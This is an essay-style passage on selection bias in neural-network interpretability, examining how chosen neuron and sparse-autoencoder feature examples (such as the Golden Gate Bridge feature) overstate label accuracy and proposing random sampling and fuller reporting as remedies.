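Bills and colleagues published a label and a score for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, so we can see what a selection of them leaves out. The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. Huang and colleagues report that about 1,700 neurons (0.6%) score at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht note that a score of 0.718 is higher than roughly 98.5% of the neurons' scores, so about 4,600 neurons score above it.

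A random sample of ten neurons would include one of the 1,700 well-explained neurons only about 5% of the time, but anyone with the full list could fill a long article with them. OpenAI found most of these "not very interesting", so someone choosing examples is likely to select for interest as well as score. Even a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate label, since the audit of these neurons found that half of their activations fell outside the label.

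Large SAEs offer far more features to choose from. The biggest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has about 34 million features. Around 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. The table shows how many of these would have clean exemplars (top-activating examples that all fit one label) if the share of such features were high, low or tiny.

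| Share of features with clean exemplars | Number among 12 million | Expected number in a random sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,000,000 | 50 |
| 1% | 120,000 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 120 | 0.001 |

A paper could print 40 striking features in any of the three cases, so the number of good examples it shows is almost no evidence of how common they are. A random sample of 100 features would easily distinguish the first case from the other two.

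Some apparent matches in a large dictionary will also be due to chance, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out. For example, if a million features had no connection to a concept, about 1,000 would still pass a significance test at the 0.001 level. The best of these could look convincing on the texts used to find it, so researchers need to test it on new texts.

Luck affects scores in the same way. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating excerpts, the intraclass correlation of detection scores was 0.18 at best. With a correlation of 0.18, a feature picked for scoring two standard deviations above average would be expected to score only about 0.36 standard deviations above average on a new draw.

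Some evidence suggests that choosing units by hand makes little difference. Borowski compared image channels that researchers had picked as especially interpretable with randomly picked channels. Participants used each channel's exemplars to predict which of two new images would activate it more. They did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59 with photographs as exemplars and 0.18 with synthetic images).

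This suggests that recognizable exemplars are common in that network, a version of GoogLeNet. But the comparison had only ten participants, and they were right 92% of the time with photographs, which left little room for hand-picked channels to do better. The two new images also came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations, which made the task as easy as possible. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether labels for random channels hold for weaker activations.

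### Which inputs readers see for each unit

The examples printed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* come from the 20 texts that activate each feature most strongly. For a feature active on 100,000 tokens, 20 texts with one such token each would contain 0.02% of its activations. The researchers also chose the example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They disclosed both facts and linked each feature to a larger set of examples, which includes random draws from evenly spaced activation intervals between zero and the maximum.

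Evenly spaced intervals do bring in weaker examples, but they hide how common those are. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a maximum activation of 10:

| Activation | Tokens | Tokens that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| 6 to 8 | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 4 to 6 | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 2 to 4 | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| 0 to 2 | 800 | 80 (10%) |

The label fits 174 of the 1,000 tokens, or 17%. If a page shows five random examples from each of the five intervals, the label will fit an average of 14.5 of the 25, or 58%. This makes the label look more than three times as accurate as it is, because the page shows five of the 10 strongest tokens and only five of the 800 weakest.

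Suppose the page instead divides the tokens into five groups of 200, ordered by activation. The top group contains every token with an activation above 2, and 47% of its tokens fit the label. The other four groups come from the lowest interval, where 10% fit. If the page shows five random examples from each group, about 4.4 of the 25 would fit on average, or 17%. This matches the true share because every token has the same chance of appearing.

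Equal-sized groups can also lead readers to miss what the feature responds to most strongly. The ten strongest tokens make up only 5% of the top group, so five random examples from it would include one of them less than a quarter of the time. A good compromise is to keep the evenly spaced intervals and print each one's share of activations beside it, as Huben suggested after looking at the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

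### Which caveats survive in summaries

*Scaling Monosemanticity* opens with four example features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The paper says they were chosen for their straightforward meanings, so that a language model could grade them reliably. It says the four are not representative and serve only to show that interpretable features exist.

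The researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a label for each and used it to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, and their activations fitted their labels significantly better. The researchers also read through the examples for 50 random features and 50 random neurons, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

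Random selection makes this good evidence that features are easier to label than neurons. It is weaker evidence about how many features have accurate labels, because features can score higher on average even if many of their labels are poor.

Later summaries sometimes omit such caveats. OpenAI said that, according to GPT-4, labels scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) repeats that more than 1,000 neurons have high-scoring labels, but says the labels account for "most of their behavior", a much stronger claim that isn't true of the labels in the audit. The survey also omits that most labels scored poorly, and its only illustration is a neuron whose predicted activations closely match the real ones.

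When Anthropic announced the results of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it said it had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented in Claude Sonnet. The researchers had trained SAEs with millions of features, but a feature is not necessarily a distinct concept. For example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest. Anthropic highlighted the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the announcement but didn't mention that the researchers had chosen it for its clear meaning. It did keep other important caveats, including that the features cover only a small subset of the model's concepts.

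Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a later information sheet for businesses, also describes a "specific feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" but doesn't mention how the researchers chose it or what its weak activations look like. Even a short summary has room for a sentence saying that the example is unusually clear. These three cases show that caveats can get lost, but not how often.

### Intuition and testable claims

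Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition. A vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. Inspecting pictures by eye also makes it easy to cherry-pick, even unintentionally, and to see support for what one already believes.

They warn that images of a unit's preferred input encourage three assumptions: that the image represents the unit's behavior, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. They show how the first assumption can fail with the example of a neuron that responds to random noise. A method that generates the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates the neuron most strongly.

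Their evidence on the second assumption is mixed. Some studies found that neurons that respond selectively to one class of images were no more important to the network than other neurons. Leavitt and Morcos had also penalized this selectivity during training and found that accuracy barely fell and sometimes rose. But in a language study they cite, removing neurons that were selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. These results measure how much a network relies on a unit, so they don't show that a label is wrong about which inputs activate it.

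The remedy they propose is to state claims that an experiment could refute, and they show how to strengthen a weak claim step by step:

| Strength | Claim | Main weakness or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | No result could refute it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons | Finding some means little without knowing how many to expect by chance |
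| Average | If networks need selective neurons to be accurate, removing them should lower accuracy | An experiment could refute it |
| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | It predicts which inputs are affected and how much |

The strong version also includes a competing prediction. If networks rely more on directions that combine several neurons, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons.

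A gallery of well-labeled units supports only the weak claim that some units have good labels. A stronger claim might be that at least half of randomly chosen features have labels with specificity and sensitivity above 70% on new text. Leavitt and Morcos also recommend showing where an example lies in the full distribution, comparing it with a baseline, and testing whether an explanation helps people.

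### What one good example can prove

One well-tested unit is enough to show that such units exist, which is the usual defense of chosen examples. Leavitt and Morcos consider existence a weak result unless there was strong reason to doubt it. Before *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a major concern was that SAEs would not work on large commercial models, so even a few good features in Claude 3 Sonnet were informative.

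An example feature needs tests that its label could fail. The researchers tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. On every version they show, it had the highest average activation of any feature. The code-error feature was active on bugs in three programming languages but inactive on typos in ordinary English, which ruled out the simpler label "typos". These results are much harder to attribute to lucky selection than a list of top examples is.

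Such a feature is evidence that the model's activations contain information about the concept and that an SAE can find it. If changing the feature has the expected effect, as it did for both of these, the example is also evidence that the feature influences the output. The example doesn't show what share of features have accurate labels or whether the label on any other feature is right.

It also doesn't show that another SAE would find the same feature, because the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found this in three language models and concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

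Lists of chosen features are even less useful for showing that a feature is absent. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben compared the safety-relevant features that Anthropic had listed from its smallest and largest dictionaries. Only seven of the 22 listed from the smallest had counterparts in the list from the largest, which Huben took as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the lists were probably incomplete, and was 80% confident that searching the largest dictionary would turn up at least some of the other 15. Huben agreed that this was plausible. Without a full search, we can't tell whether the largest dictionary lacks those features or the researchers just didn't list them.

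### Reporting practices that limit the problem

Random samples of units are the most direct remedy, and they don't need to be large. If 70 of 100 random features have accurate labels, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between about 61% and 79%, whether the dictionary has one million features or 34 million. Researchers should also say which features they excluded before sampling. About two-thirds of features in the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* were inactive, so the share with accurate labels depends heavily on whether those are counted. Heap and colleagues (2025) and Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used random samples of features.

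Showing examples from the whole range of activations also helps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* already uses such examples to write and test labels. If readers also see how many activations fall in each part of the range, they can judge how much of the feature's behavior the label covers.

Failures are also informative, especially if researchers choose them by a stated rule. Tian and colleagues show all eight high-scoring features that did not activate on any new text, along with eight random features with high scores and middling sensitivity, and eight with low scores but high sensitivity. The last group tended to look interpretable despite the low scores, which shows readers that a score can be too low as well as too high. Li and colleagues' analysis of their system's worst-graded answers is useful for the same reason.

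These papers show that the practices are feasible, but not how widely researchers follow them.

Starting from a list of concepts instead of a list of features can also reveal gaps that even a random sample of features would miss. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, then looked for a feature for each one. They ran the model on each name and had it label the five most active features, and a person checked whether any label specifically indicated that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.
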